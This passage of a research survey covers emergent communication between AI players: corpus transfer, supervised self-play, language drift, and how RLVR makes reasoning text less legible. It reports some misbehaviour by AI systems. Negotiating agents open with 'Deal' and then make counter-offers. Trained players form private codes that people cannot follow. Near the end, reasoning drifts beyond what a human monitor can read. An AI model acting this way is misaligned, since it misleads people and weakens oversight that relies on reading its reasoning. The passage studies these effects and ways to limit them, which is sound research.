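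Larger language models can benefit from an invented corpus even when it was not produced by communication. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) used a language of shuffled brackets, in which each type of bracket must balance but different types may cross, as in "( [ ) ]". Pre-pre-training on it helped models with up to a billion weights learn natural language. Corpora that copied only the frequencies of single brackets, pairs or triples helped less, so the models benefited from the balancing rule itself.

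Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained language models on grids of cells that change state according to their neighbours. A small random network sets a new rule for each sequence, so the model has to work out the rule from what it has already seen. After 164 million tokens of this material, a model with 3 billion weights reached a perplexity 5.8% lower on web text than one without it. Training on the grids also gave a perplexity 5% lower than using ten times as much high-quality English text in the same way. Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, the parts of a network that draw on earlier tokens.

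*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), which tested pre-pretraining on brackets for English and five other European languages, reports that it doesn't always help. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds that the effect depends on the ability and the kind of synthetic data.

The result of Lee and colleagues is a problem for treating corpus transfer as a measure of likeness to human language, because cellular automata would then score as more like English than English itself. Their models went on to read billions of tokens of real text, so a little extra English beforehand could add little. On XferBench, which allows only 2 million tokens, human languages win easily. Even so, a corpus can evidently be useful because it trains a network to exploit context, and a game is only one way to produce such a corpus. To show that communication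 itself helps, researchers would have to tune brackets or cellular automata as thoroughly as Boldt and Mortensen tuned their game, then compare the best version of each on languages not used in the tuning.

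## What changes when the players start from human language instead of from scratch?

Corpus transfer trains on the invented language first and the human language second. Players can also do the reverse and learn from human examples before they play. Examples for a particular task are expensive to collect, so it matters which order makes better use of them.

### Learning first or playing first

*On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compares the two orders of supervised training and self-play. It calls any method that combines them supervised self-play. In supervised training, the players copy recorded rounds by experts who already use the target language. In self-play, the speaker and listener train together to succeed at the game. The target language has to agree with the recorded rounds and win the game. Supervised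 training enforces the first condition and self-play enforces the second. The aim is a listener that understands an expert speaker on inputs missing from the recorded rounds.

In the object game, each object had six properties with ten possible values each, giving a million possible objects, and the listener had to reproduce all six values. The speaker sent six words from a vocabulary of 60. The target language was artificial, and a program gave each of the 60 values its own word. The researchers counted how many recorded rounds a listener needed to reach 95% accuracy on new objects. In the image game, the listener had to tell the target photograph from nine distractors. The target language was English, taken from human-written captions but limited to a vocabulary of 100 words and at most 15 words per message.

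Lowe and colleagues tried these schedules:

- play first, then supervised training;
- supervised training first, then play;
- a random mixture, in which each update is supervised with a fixed probability;
- supervised training first, then alternating blocks of play and supervised training;
- the same alternation with the speaker's weights frozen, either always or at random, to limit language drift.

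For a given number of recorded rounds, the players did best in both games when they trained on all of them before any play. But in the image game, they did much worse if they never returned to those rounds after play began. The listener's score with English usually fell after a block of play, then rose above its earlier level after the next supervised block. Alternating play with supervised training in this way beat supervised training alone with both 1,000 and 10,000 recorded rounds. Freezing the speaker helped slightly, and training 50 sets of players from different random seeds and distilling them into one helped more.

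### Three explanations

Lowe and colleagues first suggest that human examples help because untrained players may never start communicating on their own. This can't be the main reason here, because players in a reduced object game with one property, ten values and ten words consistently invented a working code without examples, yet still did worse when they played before learning from human examples.

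The second explanation is that invented codes differ too much from the target language to be useful preparation. In the object game, supervised self-play beat supervised training alone only when the players had seen at least 17 recorded rounds before playing. Lowe and colleagues take this as a sign that self-play with less guidance leads to unhelpful codes. A simpler reading is that 17 rounds nearly determine the language before play begins. If the objects are random, each value has a 1 − 0.9¹⁷ = 83% chance of appearing in those rounds, so the players have seen about 50 of the 60 words.

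A further experiment removed the difference in structure. The researchers wrote 50 codes with exactly the structure of the target language but with the words and their order shuffled, as if 50 pairs of players had each invented a perfectly compositional language. They distilled these codes into one listener and then trained it on recorded rounds. This listener still needed about three times as many rounds to reach 95% as one distilled from players that had started with the recorded rounds.

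The third explanation, that a network may correct only part of a code it has already learned, survives both tests. Suppose a pair in the four-object game invents a code in which *bb* means the red circle and *aa* means the blue square. The listener then learns from human examples that *aa* means the red circle, but the examples give it no reason to change *bb*. It now has two messages for the red circle and none for the blue square. Lowe and colleagues saw this in the reduced game, where players that had first invented a code ended up giving different words the same meaning.

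If players learn from examples before they play, the examples rule out codes in advance. Of the 24 perfect codes for four objects, one example leaves 6, two leave 2 and three leave 1. Play rewards only perfect codes, so after three examples it leads players to the correct fourth message. But if players learn only four of ten words from examples, 6! = 720 perfect codes remain, and only one is the target language. All of them win the game, so self-play gives each of the other six words its own meaning, but not necessarily the right one.

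These results come from small networks that had not been pre-trained on a large body of text, so applying them to today's language models is an inference. Today's models have seen far more human examples before play, which should strengthen the advantage of learning human language first, but play can still undo some of that learning.

### Inventing first and translating later

Some earlier researchers planned to let players invent a language and then connect it to a human one. Lowe and colleagues' result counts against having the same players go on to learn the human language, because with ordinary training they first have to unlearn what they invented. A learner that worked out the rules common to many invented codes might do better, because it could use a few human examples to identify which language with those rules it was dealing with. The methods Lowe and colleagues tested don't do this.

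The modest successes of corpus transfer are compatible with this. Yao and colleagues compared pre-training on invented messages with no pre-training, whereas Lowe and colleagues compared two ways of using the same human examples. XferBench also erases what a model has learned about individual symbols before training it on human text, so the model has no wrong meanings to unlearn.

The other version of the plan uses a separate translator, like that of Levy and colleagues. Their translator learned from English captions, so the human language had to come from people anyway. Researchers would also probably need a new translator for each pair of players. When Levy and colleagues trained players on the same game from different random seeds, the translator's scores on the same test photographs were uncorrelated across the resulting codes. The players had also memorised most of their messages, and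 only 0.8% to 6.9% of those for test photographs were new, depending on the game.

*Learning to translate by learning to communicate* (2022) starts from mBART, a model pre-trained on many human languages, and adds a communication game to its training to improve translation between them.

### The two starting points side by side

| | From-scratch players | Pre-trained players |
|---|---|---|
| Game and reward | Reference, reconstruction and other games, usually with a shared reward | The same |
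| Gradient estimators | REINFORCE or straight-through Gumbel-Softmax | The same, if the experimenter has the weights |
| Message space | Set by the experimenter, with no message better than another at first | Anything the model can write, with nearly all the probability on fluent text |
| Exploration | The speaker has to stumble on messages that work | The speaker varies messages that already work |
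| Typical failure | No code at all, or one that only the partner understands | Language drift |
| What counts as success | Winning, including on new inputs | Winning while the messages remain human language |

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 3 × 10⁷⁰ different 15-token messages, compared with 10³⁰ in the image game of Lowe and colleagues. Random search would be hopeless in either space. Pre-training makes the larger space manageable by ruling out almost all of its messages, including any useful ones that look nothing like English.

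### Pre-trained models with an unfamiliar code

Some researchers give a pre-trained model a code that can't have appeared in its training text. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024), in *Searching for Structure*, did this with two copies of Meta's Llama 3 70B. The 27 objects were text descriptions, each with one of three shapes, one of three colours and an amount of one, two or three. Their names were initially random syllables such as "watopo", so the language had no structure at first. The models' weights never changed. Each model's prompt contained a vocabulary for 15 of the objects, and whenever the model produced a new name for an object, that name replaced the old one. The models then took turns as speaker and listener, with four candidates in each round.

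They won about 70% of rounds at the start and about 75% later, which was not a significant rise. Guessing would win 25%. The names did become more structured. In the most structured run, names containing *pepi* referred to two items and names ending in *pitite* to three. But the names almost stopped distinguishing colour, and *ginupitite* meant three of the second shape in orange, green or blue. This loss does little harm in the game, because players whose names left out colour completely would still win about 89% of rounds if the three distractors were random picks from the 27 objects.

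The names also grew longer during play, and by the end only 62% of them were distinct on average. Passing the vocabulary through eight generations of models made it easier to learn, but the names became even longer and more ambiguous. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the models were under no memory pressure, because the whole vocabulary fitted easily into the prompt.

Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, ran the same game with 45 people, 30 in pairs and 15 with the model as partner. People found the language much harder to learn than the models did. After two passes through it, they reproduced 10% of the names exactly, while the models, which had the right answer in their prompts, reproduced 45%. Yet pairs of people improved from 52% to 80% over four rounds and kept 84% of their names distinct. Mixed pairs reached 66%, and 9 of the 15 people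 believed their partner was human.

The names from mixed pairs of a person and a model were closer in length and variety to those of people than to those of models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the model was the more flexible partner. They may be right, but a person wrote many of the names in each mixed pair, so we would expect some resemblance anyway.

### Inventing a code without changing any weights

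The Llama models started from a vocabulary and reshaped it, whereas Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, gave their models no starting vocabulary. Two copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini played 200 rounds with eight objects (two colours, two shapes and two sizes) and four candidates per round. Each model could see the last 20 rounds, and in one condition it also kept a private notebook of up to 150 words, which it rewrote every round. The table shows success over the last 50 rounds.

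| Possible messages | Last 20 rounds only | With a notebook |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 86.7% |
| 64 | 58.0% | 76.0% |

With eight messages for eight objects, a perfect code has to use every message. If the speaker gives two objects the same message, only one unused message may be left to repair the mistake, and both players have to settle on it. Spare messages make repairs easier, which may also partly explain why Chaabouni and colleagues' from-scratch players needed many more messages than objects. With 64 messages, the players without notebooks did worse again, and doubling the window to 40 rounds didn't help. The larger channels had only three runs each, so the exact figures are uncertain.

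Anand and colleagues used GLM-5 as the speaker and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the listener, with an optimiser rewriting their prompts. In the game with 4,096 objects and eight candidates, the pair won 90.6% of rounds on new objects, even without any record of past rounds in the prompts. Chance is 12.5%, but a better comparison is a listener that doesn't know the code and only notices repetition, for example by expecting two letters of the object to match when two blocks of the message match. That listener would win 58.9% of rounds.

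The game with 216 objects and 20 candidates, where the message is too short for a separate block per letter, was much harder. The same method won 11.2% of rounds on new objects, compared with 5.6% for the repetition strategy. The listener had won only 30 of 471 rounds, so it rarely had a correct example to learn from. When the researchers put the speaker's rule into the listener's prompt, the listener won 96.8% of rounds, so it could apply the rule but not discover it.

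They then penalised the speaker for giving two objects the same message, kept successful rounds in the listener's record for longer, and optimised the speaker before the listener. The speaker settled on a rule in four of seven attempts. Of ten runs that went on to optimise the listener, one succeeded fully, scoring 87.8% on new objects, and the other nine averaged 14.1%. With a different model rewriting the listener's prompt, all four runs succeeded.

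In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) gave pre-trained models a different reason to depart from English, which was to save space. The players, which can process both images and text, had to pick out a target from ten images. The speaker either described the target in ordinary English or first devised a compact vocabulary for those ten images. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and descriptions of about ten characters, the players won 89% of rounds on pictures of flags using the compact vocabulary and 79% using English. They also won more often with the compact vocabulary on photographs of everyday scenes. Outsiders who did not know about the vocabulary understood the messages less well.

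The ten characters don't include the vocabulary, which the speaker could share with the listener beforehand. GPT-4o's vocabularies had 10.6 entries on average, about one per image. Identifying one of ten images takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so with an agreed list a single letter would be enough. The gain in accuracy therefore mostly measures how useful it is to agree on names in advance.

### New codes or old knowledge?

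In most of these experiments, the link between signal and meaning is new. No text ties "watopo" to a particular shape, and a speaker gains little from a private rule until the listener shares it. Much of the rest of how the players communicate comes from pre-training or the prompt.

The Llama models received objects as text, with shape, colour and amount already separated and labelled in English, whereas a from-scratch network that sees photographs has to find such categories itself. The prompts of Talebirad and colleagues also told the speaker to give different objects different codes and to reuse the same code for the same object, rules that from-scratch players have to discover through the reward. These advantages help explain why language models can do well within 200 rounds, while from-scratch players need many thousands.

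Kouwenhoven's dissertation, *Collaborative meaning-making* (2025), includes the Llama experiments and also reports on agents trained from scratch on photographs. Their codes did not reflect human concepts, and the agents could communicate about random noise, as Bouchacourt and Baroni had found. The contrast with Llama is large, but pre-training is not the only difference, since the from-scratch agents saw photographs and Llama read labelled attributes.

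Anand and colleagues' codes show the clearest signs of prior knowledge. In the easier game, the speaker numbered the eight letters in the order its prompt listed them and wrote the numbers in binary. A programmer would make the same choice among the 8! = 40,320 ways to match eight letters with eight blocks of three binary symbols. In the harder game, the successful code read the object as a number in base six and converted it to binary. By default, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the prompts of both players, so the players could share its habits even though they were different models. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the structure came from what the models already knew.

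The words that Carmeli and colleagues' models coined often came straight from English. When asked to describe a photograph in one word, GPT-4o sometimes produced blends such as "Surfdog" and "Laptopcat" without being told to invent words.

But knowing a human language evidently doesn't make a model build a new one on the same principles. The models of Talebirad and colleagues could read the three features of every object in their prompts and had learned from compositional languages, yet most of their codes gave each object an unrelated message, and most speakers used six or fewer messages for the eight objects. Some speakers also reassigned a message mid-game, which made the listener's notes wrong. Llama's names grew longer when nothing penalised length, much as from-scratch players' messages do.

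The choice of player matters when studying how language arose. Galke and Raviv point out that most similarities between large language models and people could be due to the models' training on human data. A human-like pattern in a code shaped by Llama or GLM-5 is therefore weak evidence that communication produces the pattern. Researchers could learn more by removing the players' advantages one at a time. They could replace "colour: orange" with arbitrary marks, shuffle the order in which each player's prompt lists the letters, and use separate models to rewrite the two prompts. Any structure that remained after all these changes would be much harder to attribute to the training text.

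## Why does a pre-trained model's language drift, and what limits the drift?

When two agents pre-trained on English are trained further only on a communication game, their English often gets worse as their score rises. The reward doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on whether the listener acts correctly.

### How training moves a speaker away from English

Suppose a speaker in the four-object game sees the red circle and says "red circle" 90% of the time and "red red" 10% of the time. The listener answers correctly after 90% of the "red circle" messages and 95% of the "red red" ones, so the average reward is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.905. On average, a REINFORCE update changes a message's logit by its probability times the difference between its reward and this average. "Red red" therefore gains 0.1 × 0.045 = 0.0045, and "red circle" loses the same amount. The steps are small,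 but no term in the formula counteracts them, so "red red" ends up with almost all the probability.

If an English phrase and an alternative won equally often, the average update would be zero, so the reward would not restore the English phrase if the speaker began to lose it. The entropy bonus, which helps from-scratch speakers explore, would push the two phrases towards equal use. A listener that is still learning makes drift easier because it gets better at interpreting whatever it receives, so an odd phrase that confuses it at first may soon work as well as the English one.

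### Lost grammar, lost meaning and private conventions

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish three kinds of drift.

| Kind of drift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Grammar and fluency | "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?" |
| Semantic | What the words refer to | "punk" comes to mean a child |
| Pragmatic | What a listener concludes from a fluent, true sentence | "Mike has a hat" picks out one of two pictures in which he has one |

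Structural drift is the easiest to detect, because an ordinary language model gives broken sentences a low probability. To detect semantic drift, a researcher also needs to know what the speaker saw. Pragmatic drift can occur even when every message is good English, so the surest test is to have people play as the listener. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) uses the related term functional drift for language that leads to unexpected actions, as when an agent agrees to a deal and then makes a different trade.

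*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) reports drift in a negotiation game. The team, at Facebook, collected 5,808 dialogues in which two people divided up some books, hats and balls. Each person had a private value for every item, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The team trained networks to imitate these dialogues, then fine-tuned them with REINFORCE. When both partners kept learning, their messages diverged from human language, so the team froze one partner and gave the other a supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates.

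This kept the messages fluent, but the learner became good at bargaining with its frozen partner rather than with people. It scored 7.1 out of 10 against the partner, which scored 4.2. Against people it scored only 4.3, compared with 4.7 for a model trained only by imitation. Another version, which also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation, often opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the simulated partner was likely to accept whatever followed "I agree" because the phrase usually comes near the end of the human dialogues, where partners rarely bargain further. Freezing a partner preserves how it interprets messages, along with any differences between its reactions and those of people.

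### A measured case: French to German through English

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a game in which they could measure drift directly. The speaker translates a French sentence into English, and the listener translates the English into German. Both networks had learned to translate from transcripts of TED talks. They then trained together on the captions of about 30,000 photographs, which exist in all three languages. The listener learned by cross-entropy and the speaker by REINFORCE, with the reward

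R = log p(German | English message),

where p is the probability that the listener gives to the correct German sentence. The human English captions played no part in this reward. The researchers used them only to score the speaker's English. They also capped the length of the messages, because the speaker otherwise tended to repeat the same word.

Two terms added to the reward were meant to limit drift. The fluency reward is the log-probability of the message under a separate language model. The photograph reward is the log-probability of the right photograph given the message, according to a network trained to match photographs with human captions. The table gives BLEU scores out of 100, with the fluency reward computed by a language model trained on image captions.

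| Fine-tuning | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Listener only, speaker frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both players, German reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both players, with photograph reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both players, with fluency reward | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Both players, with fluency and photograph rewards | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Most of the improvement in German required no drift. Training only the listener added 6.1 points, as it adjusted from talks to captions. Training the speaker too added another 2.1 points but lowered the English score by 14.8 points.

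Without the extra rewards, the speaker's message for a sentence about an old man in a black jacket began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. The listener still produced a German sentence about an older man in a black shirt looking at the table. In one run, the speaker used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English had "child". No training text linked the two words, so the speaker and listener must have formed the link themselves.

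A fluency reward alone can't rule out such swaps. In the four-object game, there are 24 ways to give each object its own phrase from "red circle", "red square", "blue circle" and "blue square". All 24 use the phrases equally often, so a language model gives them the same average score, but only one gives the phrases their English meanings. Lee and colleagues give the example of a speaker that conveys two elephants and a lion with a grammatical sentence about democracy. The language model can't detect the mismatch because it scores the message without the French sentence. The photograph reward can, because a network trained on human captions would not match that sentence with a picture of elephants.

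In practice, the fluency reward preserved more meaning than this argument suggests. The speaker started with correct English, and to swap two words it would have to pass through a stage in which the listener misread both. The speaker trained with this reward mostly lost detail. In the old man's caption, it left out the colour of the jacket. On the TED talks, it produced only 21% of the adjectives in the human translations, compared with 32% after training on the German reward alone and 33% with both extra rewards. The photograph reward, by contrast, does less to keep the English fluent, probably because a jumble of the right nouns is enough to identify a picture.

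The photograph reward added only 1.2 points of English BLEU when the language model was trained on captions and 2.0 when it was trained on Wikipedia, though both gains were statistically significant. More surprisingly, restraining the speaker also improved the German translations. The speaker chooses from about 20,000 tokens at each position, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra rewards help by narrowing the search.

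### Penalties for leaving the original model

Another common remedy is to penalise the KL divergence between the speaker's current policy P and a reference model Q. In an appendix, Lu and colleagues show how this relates to other remedies. Written out, the penalty is

KL(P ‖ Q) = −H(P) − E_P[log Q].

Lowering it therefore raises the entropy of the speaker's policy and the probability that Q gives to the speaker's messages. It combines an entropy bonus with a fluency reward. With the two distributions exchanged,

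KL(Q ‖ P) = −H(Q) − E_Q[log P].

Training can't change the entropy H(Q), so lowering this version of the KL divergence amounts to supervised training on text from Q. Supervised self-play, which mixes game rounds with training on human examples, does this with human text as Q.

Lu and colleagues tried KL(P ‖ Q) in the translation game, with a language model trained on captions as Q. Both the English and the German were worse than with no protection. Without the entropy term, the penalty improved both, although the English still drifted. The reference model did not receive the French sentence, so, like the fluency reward, it could not detect fluent English that mistranslated the French. A frozen copy of the original speaker, given the same input, is a stricter reference because it would almost never call a red circle "blue square".

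### Choosing among sentences instead of changing the model

Lazaridou and colleagues tested several remedies for drift with people as listeners. In their game, the speaker had to describe a clip-art scene so that the listener could tell it from a similar one. The speaker started from a captioner, a network trained to describe a single picture without comparing it to others.

Instead of changing the captioner's weights, they tried freezing them. The frozen captioner proposes 20 captions for the target, and a small new network, the reranker, learns from the game which caption to send. One version, the "noisy channel" reranker, chooses caption s with a probability proportional to

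p(target | s, both pictures) × p(s | target).

The first factor is the estimated probability that a listener will pick the target after reading the caption s, and the second is the captioner's probability for s. Another version, the "product of experts", learns a general score for how well a caption suits the pair of pictures. The table shows each speaker's success on difficult pairs of pictures, both with the listener that learned alongside it and with people, who made 400 choices per speaker.

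| Speaker | Listener trained with it | People |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, no English | 98% | 50% |
| Captioner without game training | 77% | 78% |
| Captioner fine-tuned on the game | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Trained on captions and the game together | 94% | 71% |
| Reranker, product of experts | 92% | 81% |
| Reranker, noisy channel | 83% | 86% |

Every method that used the game to update the captioner's weights made it harder for people to understand than the original captioner. The KL penalty recovered only 7 of the 16 points lost. Only the rerankers were easier for people to understand than the original, and only the noisy-channel version's advantage was statistically significant. Reranking, however, depends on a captioner that already proposes relevant sentences. A general-purpose language model might not produce a suitable one among its 20 candidates.

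Even a reranker can drift pragmatically. In one experiment, the speaker chose among captions that people had written for the target instead of the captioner's proposals, so every message was fluent and accurate. When only the reranker learned, people succeeded in 92% of rounds and the trained listener in 88%. When the game also trained both players' vision networks, the trained listener rose to 96% and people fell to 88%. In one round, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People could only guess, but the trained listener chose correctly. The players may have used the sentence to mean a yellow hat, or simply the darker picture.

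One way to prevent such private agreements is to keep the listener from learning. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) argues that a fixed listener largely prevents semantic drift because it ties communication to the listener's original training data. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of their speakers with a listener that had learned from human captions and then stayed fixed. People's success rose from 69% to 75% for the speaker with a KL penalty and from 81% to 86% for the product-of-experts reranker. It barely changed for the noisy-channel reranker and fell from 71% to 68% for the speaker trained on captions and the game together. A fixed listener does not always help, and as the negotiators showed, a speaker can still learn to exploit it. Freezing the speaker rules out drift in what it says, but in the translation game the frozen speaker scored 5.5 German BLEU points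 lower than the best restrained speaker.

### Seeded iterated learning

Iterated learning made invented codes more regular by passing them through new learners. Lu and colleagues adapted it to preserve an existing language. Their method, seeded iterated learning, starts from a pre-trained speaker and listener, called the students, and repeats four steps.

1. Copy both students to make two teachers.
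2. Let the teachers play the game for a fixed number of steps, with both learning from the reward. The score rises and the language begins to drift.
3. Have the teacher speaker write its most probable message for each of many inputs. Train the student speaker to copy these messages, for a limited number of steps.
4. Freeze the student speaker and train the student listener to play with it. The students are now ready to be copied again.

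The method uses no human text after pre-training. Like ordinary iterated learning, it relies on networks learning regularities before exceptions. The student has already been trained on English, so it copies the parts of the teacher's language that fit English more readily than the teacher's new quirks. Ordinary iterated learning starts each generation with an untrained network, which would lose the English as well as the quirks. When each student instead started from the original pre-trained model, the game score soon stopped improving.

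The researchers first tested seeded iterated learning on a reconstruction game whose objects had five properties with five possible values each, making 3,125 objects in all. The target language had a separate word for each of the 25 values. The players learned it from only 10 objects, reached about 65% accuracy, and then played the game with 30 others. On the remaining objects, the researchers measured how often the listener recovered each value and how often the speaker used the right word for it. Seeded iterated learning did better on both measures than training on the reward alone or supervised self-play. With those two methods, the listener recovered more values than the speaker named correctly, so some of the wrong words must have become a private code.

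The teachers' period of play had to be of medium length. If it was too short, imitation kept interrupting their learning, and if it was too long, their language had already drifted. The number of imitation steps mattered less than expected. Too many steps led the student to copy the teacher's quirks only when it imitated the teacher's full probabilities instead of its single most probable message.

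The next experiment applied the method to the translation game with newly trained networks, using the straight-through estimator for the speaker. The table shows each method's BLEU scores at the point in training when its German was best.

| Method | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 29.39 | 15.68 |
| Frozen speaker | 29.39 | 22.02 |
| Game reward only | 14.50 | 27.11 |
| Supervised self-play, weight 0.1 on human examples | 19.16 | 27.43 |
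| Supervised self-play, weight 1 | 29.73 | 27.35 |
| Supervised self-play, weight 5 | 30.84 | 24.64 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.40 | 28.29 |

Seeded iterated learning produced the best German without any loss in English. It scored less than one point higher in German than well-tuned supervised self-play, but it uses no human examples during play. It also preserved the speaker's meaning without improving it. Given the English, a separate network identified the right photograph among 20 candidates 21.7% of the time, compared with 21.9% before play and 23.7% for supervised self-play with a weight of 1.

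Twenty-two people compared pairs of English translations from these systems and almost always rejected those of the speaker trained on the reward alone. They preferred translations from seeded iterated learning to those from the pre-trained model 60% of the time when they could see the French, and 41% of the time when they could not, but neither result was statistically significant. When the researchers stopped seeded iterated learning partway and continued with ordinary play, the English began to deteriorate at once, so the repeated teaching had not made the speaker resistant to drift.

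A few months later, the same group found weaknesses in both leading methods. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), models trained with supervised self-play kept their English for about 150,000 steps before it collapsed. Scores taken when the German result is best can miss this collapse. Giving the human examples more weight only delayed it. Just as the collapse began, the gradients from the game and from the human examples started to point in opposite directions. The timing suggests that this conflict caused the collapse, but the researchers did not test this by changing the gradients. Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but its speaker gave real human translations a lower probability than the supervised self-play speaker did.

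The combined method adds human examples to the teachers' training, while the students only imitate their teachers. It avoided the collapse, had the highest English BLEU and matched the other methods in German. It also gave human translations a higher probability than plain seeded iterated learning did, but a lower one than supervised self-play did. Adding human examples to the students' training instead was unstable and never did as well.

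### Drift in reasoning models

A similar problem affects language models that reason in text before they answer. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), in which a program checks only the final answer. The reasoning is much like a message from the model to itself, so the speaker and listener share all their weights and adapt together.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a mathematical account. Let x be a question, z the reasoning and y the answer. Let P be the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write, and π the model. They define drift as

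LD(π) = E_x[ KL( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) ) ].

They assume that texts have a limited length and that every model, the training data and P all give every possible text a probability above zero. They treat an RLVR run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, and a supervised run as any sequence whose cross-entropy on the training data never rises. They then prove three theorems.

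- **RLVR permits unlimited drift.** Consider a policy that always writes the reasoning people would be least likely to write, then gives the right answer. Mixing more and more of this policy into the model never lowers the reward, but pushes the probability of all other reasoning towards zero, so the drift grows without limit.
- **Supervised training has a finite limit.** A model that gave some text in the data a vanishing probability would have an ever larger cross-entropy, which the definition of a supervised run forbids.
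- **Limiting drift limits reward.** For any limit ε on drift, there is a looser limit δ that allows a strictly higher expected reward.

The theorem about RLVR shows what can happen, and Sullivan and Koller say that RLVR does not by itself cause drift. The limit on supervised training may also be very loose, because it grows with the largest ratio of a text's probability in human writing to its probability in the training data, which can be enormous for long texts.

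They hypothesise that drift occurs when a model must discover behaviour it doesn't already have. To test this, they trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with five runs each of RLVR and supervised training. They measured how legible a model's reasoning was by showing part of it, without the question, to three other models and checking how well those models guessed the first model's answer.

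RLVR made the reasoning of Llama and Gemma less legible than supervised training did. Over all the cut-off points, the difference was −0.24 for Llama and −0.17 for Gemma, and it remained between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen it was +0.02. Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, whereas the other two could solve 8% or less. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning was also less legible between separate RLVR runs than between separate supervised runs, so the RLVR runs had not drifted in the same direction.

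These results fit the hypothesis, but they come from only three models, and Qwen differs from the others in general ability as well as in how new the task was to it. The supervised models also had human-written solutions to copy. Reasoning can also be hard to follow because it is confused, rather than because the language has drifted. In the paper's example of drift, a model mistakes the cost of grooming a dog for the cost of the dog, which could be an ordinary error.

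### How much the third theorem proves

Sullivan and Koller conclude from the third theorem that developers can't keep a model's reasoning readable without giving up performance. They did not test the theorem experimentally, and its proof depends on the model's answers, not its language. The best possible policy always answers correctly, so it gives every wrong answer a probability of zero. The proof assumes that human writers give every wrong answer some probability. Drift is measured by KL divergence, which is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that humans give some probability. A model that is always right therefore has infinite drift, however clearly it writes. A model with finite drift must sometimes answer wrongly, so mixing in a little of the perfect policy raises its reward.

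The divergence splits into a part for the reasoning and a part for the answer:

KL( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) ) = KL( P(z | x) ‖ π(z | x) ) + E_z[ KL( P(y | x, z) ‖ π(y | x, z) ) ],

where the average in the last term is over human reasoning. Imagine a model that writes reasoning exactly as people do and then gives the right answer whatever the reasoning was. The first part is zero and the reward is the highest possible. If drift counted only the reasoning, the third theorem would therefore be false. The other two would survive, because the proof for RLVR changes the reasoning itself, and the limit on total drift in supervised training also limits each part.

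Sullivan and Koller anticipate this objection. They argue that human-like reasoning mostly leads to wrong answers on a task that people usually fail, so if a model wrote such reasoning and still answered correctly, its words would have to mean something different. This would concern anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, because the text would no longer explain the answer. But the answer may not depend on the text, in which case the words have not changed their meaning. The model could also write correct arguments in plain English that few people would have thought of. The definition counts this as drift too, because the model no longer writes the mistaken arguments people usually make.

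The theorem also doesn't show how much a limit on drift reduces reward, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose a question has two possible answers and people choose the right one 99% of the time, whatever reasoning they write. A model that reasons as they do but is wrong once in a thousand times has a drift of 0.02 bits. If it is wrong once in a million times, the drift is 0.12 bits, and even at one error in 10¹⁰⁰ it is only 3.2 bits. Drift approaches infinity as the error rate approaches zero, but so slowly that a modest limit would barely reduce reward in this example.

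The direction of the divergence also matters, because KL(P ‖ π) is large when a model fails to produce what people write but increases little when the model adds nonsense. A model that wrote like people half the time and produced gibberish otherwise would give every human text at least half the probability that people give it, so its drift by this measure would be at most 1 bit.

With the divergence reversed, KL(π ‖ P), a model could earn the highest reward with finite drift, in ordinary human language. It could write only what people write when they get the answer right, and its drift would be −log₂ of the share of people who do. If one person in a thousand succeeds, that is about 10 bits for the whole response, however long it is. The original direction would also allow this without the assumption that people give every wrong answer some probability. If the reference contained only correct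 human solutions, a model that matched it exactly would have no drift and a perfect score.

Whether making reasoning readable lowers performance depends on the method and has to be tested by experiment. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, cited by Sullivan and Koller, found that penalizing the model for mixing languages made its reasoning more readable but lowered its performance. In the translation game, however, the rewards that kept the English from drifting also improved the German translations.

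*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compared several restraints on a 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3, using competition mathematics. In tandem training, the model being trained (the learner) writes each solution together with a frozen copy of its original self, and a coin toss after every word determines which of them continues. Only the final answer earns a reward, and only the learner's own words contribute to its training. Reasoning that the original model can't continue therefore tends to earn no reward. The table shows how often the learner, working alone, solved a problem at least once in four attempts, and how improbable its reasoning was under the original model, measured as cross-entropy in nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

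| Training | Solved in four attempts | Original model's surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | 55.6% | 0.129 |
| Ordinary RLVR, stopped early | 53.1% | 0.114 |
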